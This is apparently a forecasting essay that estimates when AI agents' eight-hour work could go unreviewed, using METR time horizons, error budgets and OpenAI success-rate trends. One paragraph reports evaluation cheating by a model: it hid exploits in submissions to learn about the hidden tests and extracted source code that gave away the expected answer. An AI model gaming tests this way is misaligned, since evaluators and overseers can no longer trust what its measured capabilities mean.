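Much larger speed-ups have little support. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. The employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

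The effect of the slope depends on which horizon stays fixed. The table holds the 50 percent horizon at 16 hours. If the 80 percent horizon stays at 3 hours 6 minutes instead, the same range of slopes moves the date by only six months. If the true 50 percent horizon were 24 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the calculated date almost three months later. The date also depends on the shape of the curve. A constant hazard makes it five months earlier, while a Weibull curve makes it about two months later.

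The 12-month adoption delay is a placeholder, because no one has published data on how long firms keep reviewing work after review stops being worthwhile. People can change their habits quickly when a wrong answer does little harm. For example, in 2026 several teams at OpenAI saw attendance fall at the sessions they held to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

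According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI said they would rather work with its latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. This preference doesn't mean they would use the model's work unchecked. At Anthropic, METR heard that research still advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

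How well the firm can sort its tasks could matter as much as any input in the table. The calculation requires 95 percent success across all eight-hour tasks, but the event requires only that most of them go unchecked. Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, and the firm knows in advance which half it solves. The firm can then stop reviewing that half as soon as the 50 percent horizon on real work reaches eight hours. In the middle case, that happens in February 2027, 20 months earlier. Nobody can sort tasks that well, so sorting could bring the date forward by at most about 20 months.

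### Why a band around the trend is too narrow

Malo and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 102 to 154 days. With the middle case's 7.4 doublings, the event would fall between May 2028 and June 2029. This range reflects only the uncertainty in the fitted doubling time, not the uncertainty of the whole forecast.

The horizons depend on how long each task takes a human, which is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14 percent. But a systematic error that moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3 would make the forecast date about five months earlier or later.

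ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that cannot be detected from METR's public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. That would understate recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

If these errors are independent and their ranges are equally likely to contain the true values, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The doubling time contributes about six months either side, the real-work ratio ten months, the slope six months and the human times five months. Together they give 14 months either side, more than twice the error from the doubling time alone. The required success rate is left out because the firm sets it and the forecaster could ask what it is.

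Cheating adds an error that is harder to put a range on. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes prompt wording can affect how often models cheat, so a measured time horizon may depend partly on that wording.

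### If the real-work ratio grows

The calculation so far holds the real-work ratio constant. Epoch AI raises the possibility that agents will keep improving faster on easily checked tasks than on ordinary work, which would make the ratio grow.

In the next table, the ratio starts at 10 in May 2026 and the test horizon keeps doubling every four months. The last column gives the length of test task that agents would complete with 95 percent success on the date of the event.

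| Real-work ratio | Doubling time on real work | Date of the event | 95 percent horizon on test tasks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 4 months | October 2028 | 80 hours |
| Doubles every 24 months | 4.8 months | April 2029 | 220 hours |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6 months | January 2030 | 1,000 hours |
| Doubles every 8 months | 8 months | April 2031 | 13,000 hours |

If the ratio doubles every 12 months, the delay is 15 months, less than the effect of a seven-month doubling time. Faster growth in the ratio causes a much longer delay, but is harder to believe over several years. In the bottom row, when agents first did a day of real work with 95 percent success, they would complete test tasks of more than six working years equally reliably.

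If the ratio doubled every five months, the forecast date would move to August 2038, when the test horizon would be 57 billion hours. A ratio could grow that quickly for a year or two, but the extrapolation stops being meaningful long before 2038. A forecaster who expects the ratio to grow should therefore say when the growth will stop.

### A cross-check with OpenAI's success rates

Another way to estimate the date is to extrapolate success on real tasks, without using the METR horizon or the real-work ratio. According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded without intervention on 13 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35 percent in October.

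The log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) are the natural quantity to extrapolate, because METR's curve implies that they rise in a straight line for tasks of a given length if the horizon doubles at a steady pace and the slope stays the same. A straight line through the success percentages would pass 100 percent in July 2028, which is impossible for a success rate.

The log-odds rose from −1.90 to −0.62, or by 0.183 a month. At that rate, the further rise of 2.01 needed to reach 80 percent would take 11 months, until September 2027. Reaching 95 percent requires a rise of 3.56 from −0.62, which would take 19 and a half months, until mid-2028.

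That is about a year earlier than the May 2029 date for a real-work ratio of 33, the case that also draws on OpenAI's data. A small part of the difference comes from task length, since the geometric midpoint of four to eight hours is 5 hours 40 minutes. Most of it comes from the pace, since a four-month doubling time would raise the log-odds by only 0.115 a month with the slope of OpenAI's October curve, 0.66.

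A line through two points is weak evidence for any date. It always fits both points exactly, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the error. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

Suppose researchers had learned to delegate easier tasks by October, and the October agents would have succeeded at only 28 percent of tasks like those of March. The same method then forecasts 95 percent success on the March mix in early 2029. If researchers had instead moved to harder tasks, and the October agents would have succeeded at 42 percent of the March ones, the forecast is the end of 2027. A change in task mix worth seven percentage points in either direction therefore gives a range of about 14 months.

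The forecast also conflicts with the results for shorter tasks. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent over the same months, a slower rise in log-odds than for the longer tasks. If both trends continue, they cross in December 2027 at about 87 percent, after which agents would be more reliable on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. The shorter tasks would reach 95 percent in July 2028, after the longer ones. At least one of the trends therefore has to change before it reaches 95 percent. If success on the longer tasks rises at the slower pace of the shorter ones after October 2026, it reaches 95 percent in October 2028.

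Even a measured 95 percent would show only that agents had reached the assumed threshold for dropping review, not that anyone had dropped it.
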